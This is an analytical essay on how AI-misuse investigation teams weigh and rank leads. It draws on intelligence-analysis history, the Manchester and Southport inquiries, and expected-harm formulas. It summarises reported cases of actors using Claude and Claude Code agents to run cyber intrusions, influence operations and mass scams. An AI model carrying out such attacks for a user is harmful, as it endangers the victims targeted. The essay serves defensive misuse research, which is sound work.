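The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the evidence behind the judgement is, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. For the forty accounts, a team could write, "These accounts are unlikely (23%) to belong to a fraud crew. Our confidence is low because we guessed how often each explanation turns out to be true." From the second sentence, a manager can see that a little more work could change the estimate a lot.

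Likelihood and confidence are harder to separate than the rule implies. Someone who is 99% sure has almost no room for doubt, so "almost certain, with low confidence" makes little sense. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel found in 2023 that analysts and members of the public both treat the two as related.

Misuse teams also deal with very low probabilities, where the words are least useful. The directive has no term for anything below 1%, and the chance that a single classifier flag reflects real misuse can easily be that low. A lead about a biological weapon could matter at a probability of one in a thousand, but no word in the table would distinguish that from one in a million. Teams should therefore write the number next to the word.

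### Looking for the steps that come next

Cynthia Grabo spent decades on strategic warning for the US government, and her handbook *Anticipating Surprise* explains how to use indicators. An analyst lists the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, such as calling up reserves or moving fuel, and then watches for them. Troops also move fuel for exercises, so an indicator helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

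The team with the forty accounts might consider these three observations. The first two columns of figures are again invented, and the last shows how each observation would change the 23%.

| Possible observation | Chance if a fraud crew | Chance if a training firm | Probability of a fraud crew afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what to say when the customer's real bank has warned her | 50% | 5% | 75% |
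| Asks for quiz questions or notes for a trainer | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| Works mostly in office hours | 60% | 60% | 23% |

The team should search for the first two and ignore the third, because fraudsters also work office hours. Trained analysts often get this wrong. In the tribe experiment, 18 of the 25 people in the ACH group wrote down 68 indicators in total, and 27 of those could have pointed either way.

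Grabo also warned against adding up indicators as if they were points, because one very specific preparation can outweigh a dozen vague ones. A missing indicator counts as evidence only if the team could have seen it had it been there. Finding no victims, for example, is only weak evidence that there are none, because the team can't hear the phone calls. When a team sets a lead aside, it can also write down which indicators would make it reopen the lead.

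The case for indicator lists is based mainly on history and Grabo's experience. Researchers have tested them much less than ACH.

### Why real warnings get lost

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how a well-informed government can be surprised. She used "signal" more narrowly than misuse teams do, to mean a clue that truly pointed to the attack, and called everything else noise. American code-breakers had read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, area by area, but they had also read Japanese reports on ships in other ports. The Honolulu message stands out in hindsight, but at the time it was one of many. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant information but too much irrelevant information around it.

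Richard Betts argued in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that some intelligence failures are inevitable because every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts take weak warnings more seriously, they raise more false alarms and people stop listening. Israel carried out an expensive mobilisation in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that didn't come, and was slow to react when Egypt did attack in October. Appointing a devil's advocate doesn't solve the problem either, because colleagues learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. Betts also thought that the leaders who received the warnings, rather than the analysts, usually made the worst mistakes.

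His argument doesn't excuse every failure, though. A team can miss a threat because it set a reasonable threshold and was unlucky, or because its procedure lost a warning the team had already picked out. The team can fix only the second kind of failure without causing more false alarms. Two British cases include both kinds.

### Manchester: a second look that came too late

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb at an Ariana Grande concert in Manchester. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had been receiving intelligence about him for six years. It had made him a "subject of interest" in 2014 and closed his file five months later, according to ITV News' *Details of MI5 file on Manchester Arena bomber revealed to inquiry* (2020). He had links to six other subjects of interest, had visited a convicted terrorist in prison and often travelled to Libya. The Independent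 reported that MI5 also had intelligence that he supported Islamic State, but did not believe he posed an imminent threat.

In the months before the 2017 Manchester Arena attack, MI5 received two more pieces of intelligence. Officers saw each as a possible national security concern but failed to discuss what they might mean, according to JURIST's *Public inquiry concludes Britain security services could have prevented 2017 Manchester Arena* (2023). MI5 neither passed the intelligence to the police nor opened an investigation.

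Separately, a review of closed subjects had identified Abedi as deserving another look. The Independent reported that MI5 had scheduled the meeting on his case for 31 May, nine days after the bombing.

MI5's own review called the decision not to investigate "understandable", but the chairman of the public inquiry, Sir John Saunders, found a "significant missed opportunity" (5 Essex Chambers, *Manchester Arena Inquiry report finds a missed opportunity*, 2023). He could not say that MI5 would have stopped the attack, but he found a realistic possibility of getting intelligence that might have stopped it.

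Betts's argument explains part of this. MI5 had about 20,000 closed subjects at the time, and spending one day on each would have occupied roughly 90 people for a year. One officer had warned that with so much work "something could potentially get through", according to Channel 4 News' *MI5 knew about Manchester Arena bomber's support for ISIS before attack*. But by the spring of 2017 the review had already picked Abedi out of the 20,000. The new intelligence and his old file were going through separate procedures, and MI5 didn't bring forward the meeting about his file when the new intelligence arrived. A rule that new information on a closed subject moves up the date of the next review would have taken very little work, though nobody can know whether it would have saved the 22 people who were killed.

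### Southport: a danger that fitted no category

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls at a children's dance workshop in Southport. His school had referred him three times between 2019 and 2021 to Prevent, the government programme that tries to keep people from becoming terrorists. David Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed the programme, describes the referrals in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025). The first came when Rudakubana was 13 and had been looking up school shootings during lessons. The later two were about posts on the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi and an interest in the London Bridge attack.

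Prevent officers closed the case each time without sending it to Channel, a panel of local agencies that offers voluntary support. They were looking for an ideology, and school shootings, Gaddafi and London Bridge share none, though all involve killing. An official review announced in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack* (2025) found that officers may have given too much weight to the missing ideology. In the review's view, the first referral should have gone to Channel. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that the review's view was also that the obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals should have counted.

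The public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford went further in its first report, published in April 2026, finding that Prevent should have referred Rudakubana to Channel on all three occasions, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*. Lancashire police had assumed from the first referral onwards that Prevent was in charge, and Fulford found it unclear whether anyone was. Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement* quotes the report's "single most important conclusion", that agencies cannot manage a risk by passing it to others and closing their own files.

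Fulford also criticised professionals who used Rudakubana's autism to excuse his growing violence, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* describes. Their mistake was to treat autism and danger as alternative explanations. Rudakubana could be both autistic and dangerous, so evidence of his autism was not evidence that he was safe. ACH would not have caught this mistake by itself, because its matrix assumes that only one explanation can be true.

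Counter-terrorism police pointed out to the inquiry that Prevent cannot force anyone to do anything and does not investigate. So even a correct referral might have changed nothing. The government responded to the report in July 2026, and the inquiry's second phase is due in spring 2027.

### What misuse teams can and cannot borrow

Misuse teams can easily make the Southport mistake because their classifiers and specialists are organised by type of harm. A user who asks about poisons one week and crowd sizes the next may fall just below the threshold for both the biology team and the violent-extremism team, so each can reasonably close its part of the case. A team can guard against this by recording closures under the user's name as well as the category, and by asking after each new signal whether the whole history suggests that someone will get hurt. One named person should be responsible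 for the file until somebody else accepts it.

The Admiralty code fits less well, because it was made for grading people's reports of what they have seen or heard. A misuse team reads the conversation itself, so it knows what the user typed but may not know why. Some requests look the same whoever makes them, and a user may lie to the model about the reason. An A1 grade for the log would therefore be correct but could be badly misleading. Teams should grade the claim that the user intends harm separately from whether the message exists.

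MI5 knew whom Abedi visited in prison and where he travelled, and teachers and local police had dealt with Rudakubana in person. A misuse team usually has only an email address, a payment record and whatever the user chose to type. It can't see whether the user has bought a knife, so its lists of indicators should consist mostly of things that would show up in conversations or on public websites. It will also remain unsure more often than MI5, however carefully it reasons.

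In other respects a misuse team is better off. When it learns of a new script layout, it can search its stored conversations, subject to its privacy rules, and find out the same day whether fifteen other accounts use it, whereas MI5 could not go back and listen to conversations it had never recorded. It can also measure how often a classifier is right by having people read a sample of its flags, which gives a percentage instead of a letter grade.

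Measuring how often investigators are right is difficult. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests that agencies use: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it proved accurate and whether it influenced a decision. Riehle finds none of them perfect. Accuracy is especially hard for misuse teams to test because they seldom learn whether the accounts they banned belonged to, say, a fraud group or a legitimate training company.

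## Estimating severity, scale, novelty and tractability

A team may estimate a 23% chance that a fraud crew runs the forty quiet accounts, but it can't decide whether to investigate from that estimate alone. A 23% chance of some fake concert tickets matters much less than a 23% chance of an attack on a hospital. The team also has to estimate how much harm would result if the lead were real, and how much of that harm an investigation could prevent.

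### Five example leads

Suppose a team has five leads and gives each of them four numbers, all invented here:

- *p* is the probability that the lead is real.
- *H* is the harm it will do if it is real and nobody acts. One unit is $100,000 of losses to victims, or anything the team considers equally bad.
- *t* is the share of that harm an investigation would avert.
- *c* is the number of hours the investigation would take.

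| Lead | Description | *p* | *H* | *t* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known type of romance scam | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| B | One account asking about a pathogen | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 40 |
| C | Accounts running AI agents against unknown networks | 0.2 | 50 | 0.6 | 60 |
| D | Large influence network with a tiny audience | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 |
| E | Vague tip from a partner about a new fraud method | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 |

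*H* combines severity and scale, because it covers the harm to everyone the lead reaches. Lead A's crew is likely to cheat 20 people of $10,000 each, a total of $200,000, or two units. A team that adds extra points for the number of victims counts scale twice. Lowering *H* because the evidence is weak counts the evidence twice, since *p* already reflects it.

### Worst case and expected harm

Expected harm, the average harm across all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is more useful for ranking leads than the worst case. Ranking by worst case will always put lead B first, along with every other question about a disease. Worst cases also do little to separate leads, because almost any lead has a terrible one. A romance scam, for example, can drive a victim to suicide.

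*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm to propose common thresholds at which AI companies would have to add safeguards. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the harm attackers would do without AI. A misuse team can use the same multiplication for a single lead. If the agents in lead C attack 100 networks, break into 5% of them and do 10 units of harm in each of those, the expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × 10 = 50 units.

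Anterola and colleagues estimate that cyber attacks would cause an extra $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. About 73% of that would come from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where each attack does fairly little damage. A team that looked only for the worst single incident would neglect these threats.

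The total illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, including the split between common and advanced attacks, so the 73% is more an assumption than a finding. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If AI defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

They give no figure for biological attacks. Sophisticated ones are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against past attempts, as researchers can with data breaches. But their model of such an attack still helps with lead B. It has six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and an attacker must get through all of them, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. In a simplified version with three stages and invented chances of 50%, 2% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.1%. If AI raised the 50% to 100%,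 the overall chance would still be only 0.2%, because the other two stages, which depend on materials and laboratory skill, would be no easier.

The multiplication can also understate an attack's likelihood. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers may have several ways through one stage, such as different methods of acquiring an agent. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

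If a successful attack would do a million units of harm, a 0.1% chance of success gives lead B its *H* of 1,000. A 0.01% chance would give an *H* of 100, and nobody has the data to say which chance is right. The team should therefore record a range for *H* as well as a single number.

Learning about the user can narrow that range. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang meant the list for companies that test models before release, but an investigator could use it for lead B. A user with a laboratory and a year to work is far more dangerous than one with neither, even if both send the same question. Crude requests are a poor guide to danger, since Anthropic notes that open talk of harm often suggests an unsophisticated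 actor, because skilled ones make their requests look like ordinary research.

Comparing lead B with a scam also means putting deaths and money on one scale. Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid this disputed conversion. A misuse team can't avoid it if the same managers assign hours to both kinds of case. At an illustrative round figure of $10 million a life, a million units equals 10,000 deaths. Managers should set this figure openly, because otherwise each investigator will use a different one without saying so.

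### When rare cases do most of the harm

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few rare cases account for most of the total. Suppose that out of 1,000 scams, 990 do 1 unit of harm, nine do 100 and one does 10,000. The typical scam does 1 unit, but the average is 11.9, and the worst scam accounts for 84% of the harm. A team that judges severity from 50 of these cases, picked at random, has a 95% chance of missing the worst one. The other 999 average about 1.9 units.

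*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of cyber attack using the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these numbers. The average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the values in the resulting distribution, so a minority of very large values must have pulled it up. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. A misuse team should expect its own members to disagree most about severity too.

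Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The range is useful because people's best guess is usually the most likely value, which ignores unlikely extreme values. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest. For lead E, a team might choose 1, 4 and 43 units, which gives *H* = (1 + 16 + 43) / 6 = 10. Using only its best guess would have given *H* = 4. One weakness of the curve is that it assumes nothing worse than *b* can happen.

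Teams that use AI to estimate severity need to check for the same error. Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In two of the nine scenarios, its answers implied that AI made attackers less harmful overall. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's reasoning that AI tools would get in attackers' way, and partly to its ranges, which were so narrow and symmetrical that they cut off the tail. Newer models may do better. The researchers advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions, so the paper is useful for its method.

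### Present reach and capacity to spread

Teams often overestimate scale by counting what an actor produces instead of whom it reaches. To avoid this with influence operations, Anthropic uses the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within a single community on one platform, while content in higher categories has spread to more platforms and wider audiences. Anthropic's ratings depend little on the size of the operation.

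| Operation | What the operators had | Where the content went | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Fake local newsrooms | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles and more than 250 commenting accounts | The network's own sites and accounts | Two |
| Fake Bengali news | 29 Claude accounts | Videos on several platforms | Three |
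| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | One Claude account | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no real engagement, and that operations reached the most people when state media distributed their work. One account backed by a radio station had wider reach than a network of about 70 websites.

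The scale measures how far content travels but not whether anyone believes it. Category Four is also not twice as bad as Category Two, so a team has to convert a category into units of harm before multiplying it by a probability. A rating also covers only what investigators have seen. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the fake Bengali news, so that operation's true reach may have been greater.

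Lead D resembles the fake newsrooms. It does almost no harm now, but a broadcaster or politician might pick up one of its stories. If the team puts the chance of that at 5% and the harm at 10 units, *H* is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Nearly all of that expected harm comes from the possibility that the network's stories will spread.

For scams, the equivalent of an audience is the number of people in contact with the scammers. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles that were in contact with at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio hired people mainly for things Claude could not do, such as live video calls, so it could have grown much larger without hiring many more. If the team found that lead A's crew worked this way, an *H* based on 20 victims would be far too low.

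Harm can also spread because other actors copy the method. A fraud method that has 50 victims and doubles every week will overtake one with a steady 5,000 within seven weeks. Few methods keep doubling for that long, though, and a team can't measure growth from two or three cases. Early on, it can learn more by asking whether the method needs rare skills, whether someone is selling a tool or lessons, and whether unconnected actors already use it. Anthropic found one influence operator building a course to teach the workflow to others.

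A lead isn't severe just because the attacker uses an AI agent. Agents let an attacker work faster and reach more targets, but in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported, a person directed every step. For lead C, the team should find out what the agents have broken into before raising *H*.

### What AI adds to the harm

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. A team could measure speed by the time from first access to theft. One group of criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale could be the number of targets per operator. The French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen API keys tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Depth could be how far an actor gets into each target. A Russian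 espionage group stole the software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design and suppliers.

Murray and colleagues express uplift as ratios. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks. If AI lets a gang make 40 attempts a year instead of 10, and succeed in 10% of them instead of 5%, volume rises fourfold and efficacy twofold. The gang then does eight times as much harm if each success does the same damage as before. The researchers also look for target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, but they have no simple formula for it.

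Every definition of uplift requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and nobody can rerun the hacktivist's campaign without Claude. Zhang notes that such comparisons can mislead because they need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. The most practical baseline for a lead is probably what similar actors did before they had AI.

A team shouldn't close a case just because uplift is small. Anthropic investigated a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Safety classifiers had kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. But the case was evidence of an active laboratory programme on such viruses. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

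Uplift also limits how much harm a ban can prevent. If lead A's crew would cheat 20 people with AI and 10 without it, cutting off the crew's access would prevent at most half the harm, which is why *t* is 0.5. Arresting the crew could prevent more of it.

### Novelty

A lead can be new in three ways, and each needs its own check. It is new to the team if nobody there has handled it, which the team can check by searching old cases and asking partners. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform, so the actor was new to Anthropic but already known to OpenAI.

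Something is new to the world if no public record describes it. This is rare. Anthropic concluded that none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. They used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, though the hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

Other crimes are old, but AI makes them possible for actors who couldn't have committed them before, usually because they couldn't afford the staff. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. An old crime doesn't belong in this group just because AI was involved, as when a scammer uses Claude to correct his spelling.

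GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind the largely autonomous attacks of November 2025, shows how a team can miss novelty. Guru and colleagues compared it with the other banned cyber accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk actors looked similar. An analyst who counted techniques, or looked for ones missing from the catalogue, would have found nothing unusual.

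The group stood out because it connected ordinary hacking tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude then ran the tools, read the results and decided what to do next through many stages of the attack. The catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that directs a whole operation.

Guru and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.27 between the number of techniques an actor used and its score on ARiES, Anthropic's measure of AI-enabled risk. The number of techniques therefore explains about 7% of the variation in scores, which makes it a poor substitute for Anthropic's judgement. Because the scores are judgements rather than records of damage, the finding doesn't show that counting techniques fails to predict harm.

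It's unclear whether novelty should affect the ranking at all. Losing your savings to a familiar scam is as bad as losing them to a new one. If a new method is likely to spread, *H* should already include that. Investigators may also find new cases more interesting, so points for novelty could give them an excuse to neglect dull cases that hurt more people.

The argument for counting novelty is that investigating a new method teaches the team more. Suppose a team expects 20 more cases of a new method, each with 10 units of harm, and a detector built from the first case would stop 30% of them. That prevents 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60 units of harm. For a familiar method with the same expected cases and harm, which existing detectors already cover, another investigation might stop only an extra 1% of cases, preventing 2 units. *H* and *t* leave out this benefit if they describe only the lead in question.

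The disagreement is mostly about whether others will copy the method. If nobody does, the detector prevents nothing. GTG-1002's methods did spread widely, but many other odd leads are one-offs. A sensible compromise is to give no points for novelty itself and to estimate separately how many future cases the investigation would help stop. Of the five leads, only C and E might have a large estimate.

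### Tractability

An investigation can reduce harm by stopping the actor, improving detection or warning others. A ban may achieve little, though teams often count it as success. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in blocked regions access to its models, and the operator was back within days. The ban on the Malian consultant stopped his design work but not the surveillance platform, which runs on local models. A better measure of success is how long an actor stays away and what it can still do in the meantime.

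Better detection can help even after a ban, because a banned operator may return with new accounts. Anthropic expected this in the Bangladeshi fake-news case, so it built detectors for the operation's habits. Warning other companies can help where Anthropic has no control. In the dating-app case, it told Apple and Google how the apps evaded their reviews, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio was using.

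For lead C, the team might expect a ban to avert 20% of the harm before the attackers return with new accounts. If warning the owners of the targeted networks would avert half of what remains, *t* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Most of that comes from the warning, so the team should spend its first hours identifying the owners.

| Lead | How an investigation would reduce the harm | *t* | Why it takes that long |
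|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban the crew, which could still run the scam by hand | 0.5 | 20 hours, because the team knows the pattern |
| B | Ban the user and alert the authorities, though the user has other sources of information | 0.3 | 40 hours, because a biologist has to read the conversations |
| C | Ban the accounts and warn the owners of the networks | 0.6 | 60 hours, because the team must identify the targets |
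| D | Ban the one account that writes all the content and tell the social media platforms | 0.8 | 30 hours, because the team must trace many sites |
| E | Build a detector for the new method | 0.4 | 10 hours, because the partner already has examples |

These estimates of hours are likely to be rough, as the Russian campaign in August showed. A team can improve its guesses by recording how long each type of case takes.

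The main objection to using tractability as a criterion is that it favours easy cases. Familiar scams take fewer hours, so teams choose them, get faster at them and choose them again. Teams then don't get the practice that would make them faster at hard cases. Judging investigators by the number of cases they close makes this worse.

The danger raised in the objection is real, but a team that ignored tractability would also waste a great deal of time. If it spends sixty hours on a case it can't affect, it can't use those hours to warn victims. Because *t* measures a share of *H*, a difficult lead can still rank high if the harm is large enough. Averting 1% of 1,000 units prevents more harm than averting all of 2.

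It can be hard to know whether a low *t* reflects the case or the team. If a team without a biologist gives lead B a *t* of 0.3, that may be partly because nobody there can tell a dangerous question from one a student would ask. Hiring a biologist might raise *t* for every biological lead and cut the hours each one takes. So when a team keeps passing over the same kind of lead because *t* is low, its managers should ask what it would take to raise *t*.

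## Combining the criteria into one ranking

A team that has estimated *p*, *H*, *t* and *c* for leads A to E still has to use the estimates to rank the leads. It can add up scores, multiply the estimates, follow a decision tree, or calculate the harm averted per hour. Lead E, the vague tip about a new fraud method, ranks last under one of these rules and first under another.

### Adding scores

Many organisations score each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A misuse team might allow about 10 points for probability and 10 for harm:

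score = 10*p* + (10/3) × log₁₀(*H*)

On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in harm adds 3.3 points, so 10 units of harm score 3.3 and 1,000 units score 10. Lead C gets 2 points for probability and 5.7 for harm, or 7.7 in total. Lead B ranks first with 10.1, followed by A with 10.0, D with 8.5, C with 7.7 and E with 6.3.

This ranks D, an influence network that almost nobody reads, above C, where AI agents are attacking unknown networks. Yet C's expected harm is 10 units and D's is about half a unit. D ranks higher because it is almost certainly real, and ten extra percentage points of probability always add one point to the score, however large the harm. Those ten percentage points add 0.05 units of expected harm if *H* is 0.5, but 100 units if *H* is 1,000.

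Additive scores can also give one criterion far more influence than anybody intended. The economist David Pannell describes an example in *Ranking environmental projects 19* (Pannell Discussions, 2013). An organisation scored most criteria from 1 to 5, but scored risk from −5 to +5 and also gave it a high weight. Risk dominated the rankings, and the staff noticed but couldn't work out why.

### Multiplying the estimates

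Multiplying *p* by *H* gives the expected harm if nobody acts. Leads B and C tie at 10 units, followed by E with 3, A with 1.8 and D with 0.475. A team that prefers adding points can get the same order by putting probability on a logarithmic scale too, because log(*p* × *H*) = log *p* + log *H*. The additive score went wrong because it added *p* instead of log *p*.

In *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, Pannell and Gibson (2014) estimated how much benefit is lost by ranking projects with a poor formula. They generated sets of 100 simulated projects from the spread of values in 129 real ones, mostly Australian. Their benchmark formula multiplied the value of the environmental asset by the improvement a project would bring, the share of people who would cooperate and the chance of success, then discounted the result for delay and divided it by cost. For each formula, they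 funded the highest-ranked projects until the money ran out, and averaged the results over 1,000 sets. The table shows how much of the benchmark's benefit each alternative lost.

| Ranking rule | Budget covers 2.5% of total cost | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the factors instead of multiplying | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| Multiply, but ignore cost | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Multiply, but ignore how much the project would improve things | 9% | 6% | 2% |
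| Add, and ignore cost | 42% | 30% | 12% |
| Right formula, estimates off by about 30% | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| Choose at random | 89% | 81% | 55% |

The simulation assumes that the benchmark is correct, so it can't prove that multiplying is right. It does show that a poor formula loses a lot of value when money is scarce, though with a large budget even a poor formula funds most of the good projects. The additive rule also had an advantage, because Pannell and Gibson chose weights that made it track the benchmark about as closely as possible.

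They concluded that decision makers usually gain more by fixing a bad formula than by collecting better data. That may not hold for misuse teams, whose estimates can be off by much more than 30%, as with lead B's *H* of 1,000 or 100. But leaving out a factor or handling it badly leads to worse decisions when the factor varies widely between projects, and *H* varies 2,000-fold across the five leads.

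### Following a decision tree

A decision tree replaces the arithmetic with a short series of questions. A team might use these:

1. Could the lead end in many deaths? If so, start today.
2. If not, would the harm reach 10 units? If not, park the lead.
3. Could an investigation avert at least a third of the harm? If so, start this week. If not, park it.

With a decision tree, the team starts investigating lead B today and C and E this week, and sets A and D aside. An investigator on a night shift can apply the tree in minutes and explain the result to a manager. Software security teams use a decision tree called SSVC to decide how quickly to patch a flaw.

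The tree is simple, but it treats a lead with 9 units of harm the same as one with half a unit, and it doesn't put C and E in order. This tree also has no question about how likely a lead is to be real, so the team would start on every worrying question about a disease today. The team could add one, but each new question doubles the number of possible paths unless some of them end early.

### Harm averted per hour

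The fourth rule uses all four estimates:

harm averted per hour = *p* × *H* × *t* / *c*

For lead E this is 0.3 × 10 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.12 units. The table compares the rules.

| Lead | Additive score | Expected harm (*p* × *H*) | Decision tree | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: romance scam | 10.0 | 1.8 | Park | 0.045 |
| B: pathogen questions | 10.1 | 10 | Today | 0.075 |
| C: AI agents attacking networks | 7.7 | 10 | This week | 0.10 |
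| D: influence network | 8.5 | 0.475 | Park | 0.013 |
| E: tip about a new fraud method | 6.3 | 3 | This week | 0.12 |

E comes first because it takes only ten hours. The five leads differ much less on this measure than on expected harm, so modest errors in *t* or *c* could change the order of E, C and B.

Large platforms already use similar formulas. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta orders posts awaiting human review by a value that depends on their predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes.

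In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to include the chance of fixing a problem when ranking what to review. They had 720 AI-generated answers, half of them wrong, and capacity to review 144. One queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and by how serious it was. Both queues included almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those in the second were fixable, compared with 43 in the first.

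The result also supports the complaint that tractability favours easy cases. The second queue left more serious errors unreviewed overall. In one run it left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because the researchers had rated that error hard to fix. They assumed every review took the same time, so the experiment doesn't test dividing by hours.

### Choosing what fits into 100 hours

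Suppose the team has 100 hours to spend and works down the per-hour list. It takes E (10 hours) and C (60 hours). Lead B needs 40 hours and only 30 remain, so the team skips to A (20 hours). These three leads avert 1.2 + 6 + 0.9 = 8.1 units and leave 10 hours, which is too few for any other lead. Taking B and C instead would have used all 100 hours and averted 3 + 6 = 9.0 units.

Working down the list fails here because it takes the cases with the most benefit per hour without checking whether they fit together in the time available. Taking the short case E first left too little time for B. Mathematicians call this kind of choice the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit. If the team could do three-quarters of the work on B for three-quarters of the benefit, the per-hour list would give the best possible result, 9.45 units, but an unfinished investigation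 may avert nothing.

With five leads, a team can check all 32 combinations in a spreadsheet, and software can do the same for a long list. The loss from following the ranking instead of choosing the best combination usually shrinks as the number of hours grows, because it is never more than the value of the first lead that didn't fit in the available hours. In this example that lead is B, worth 3 units.

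Teams should also check whether the choice of combination depends on a guess. B and C together beat E, C and A only if B's *H* is above 700. If it is 100, B and C avert 6.3 units, and B drops from third to last on the per-hour list. The 0.9-unit gain from choosing the best combination is therefore much less certain than it looks.

A team whose queue never empties has a better reason to use the per-hour list, since whatever doesn't fit this week can start next week. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) describes a classic result called Smith's rule. If each waiting job does a fixed amount of harm per hour of delay, total harm is lowest when jobs are ranked by that amount divided by the hours of work they need, highest first. Suppose the harm per hour of delay is proportional to the harm an investigation would avert, which is 6 units for C and 1.2 for E. Doing E first delays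 C by 10 hours, for a relative harm of 10 × 6 = 60. Doing C first delays E by 60 hours, for a relative harm of 60 × 1.2 = 72, so E should go first. The rule doesn't hold when the harm from delay jumps, as it would if the attackers in lead C planned to strike on Friday.

Scoring each lead separately also ignores correlations between leads. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argued that working down a priority list can miss the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, two fraud leads that rely on the same partner's doubtful information will probably both be real or both be false. A team that wants to avoid spending a month on false leads might investigate only one of them, even if both rank near the top.

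### Anthropic's additive score

In their June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic gave each of 832 banned accounts an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, calculated by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, technical skill, evidence from threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface lets the user automate |
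| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

Claude grades the actor's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used. The researchers picked accounts whose activity they knew well enough to classify. The average score was 46.8. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

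Technical skill, which analysts traditionally look at, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, about the same as the number of attack techniques (0.27). Removing skill from the score left the top six actors in the same order. A better marker was whether an actor used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 actors who did averaged 56.4 points.

Skill is relevant to harm despite the weak correlation, because a highly skilled attacker who gets little help from Claude could have a low score and still do enormous damage.

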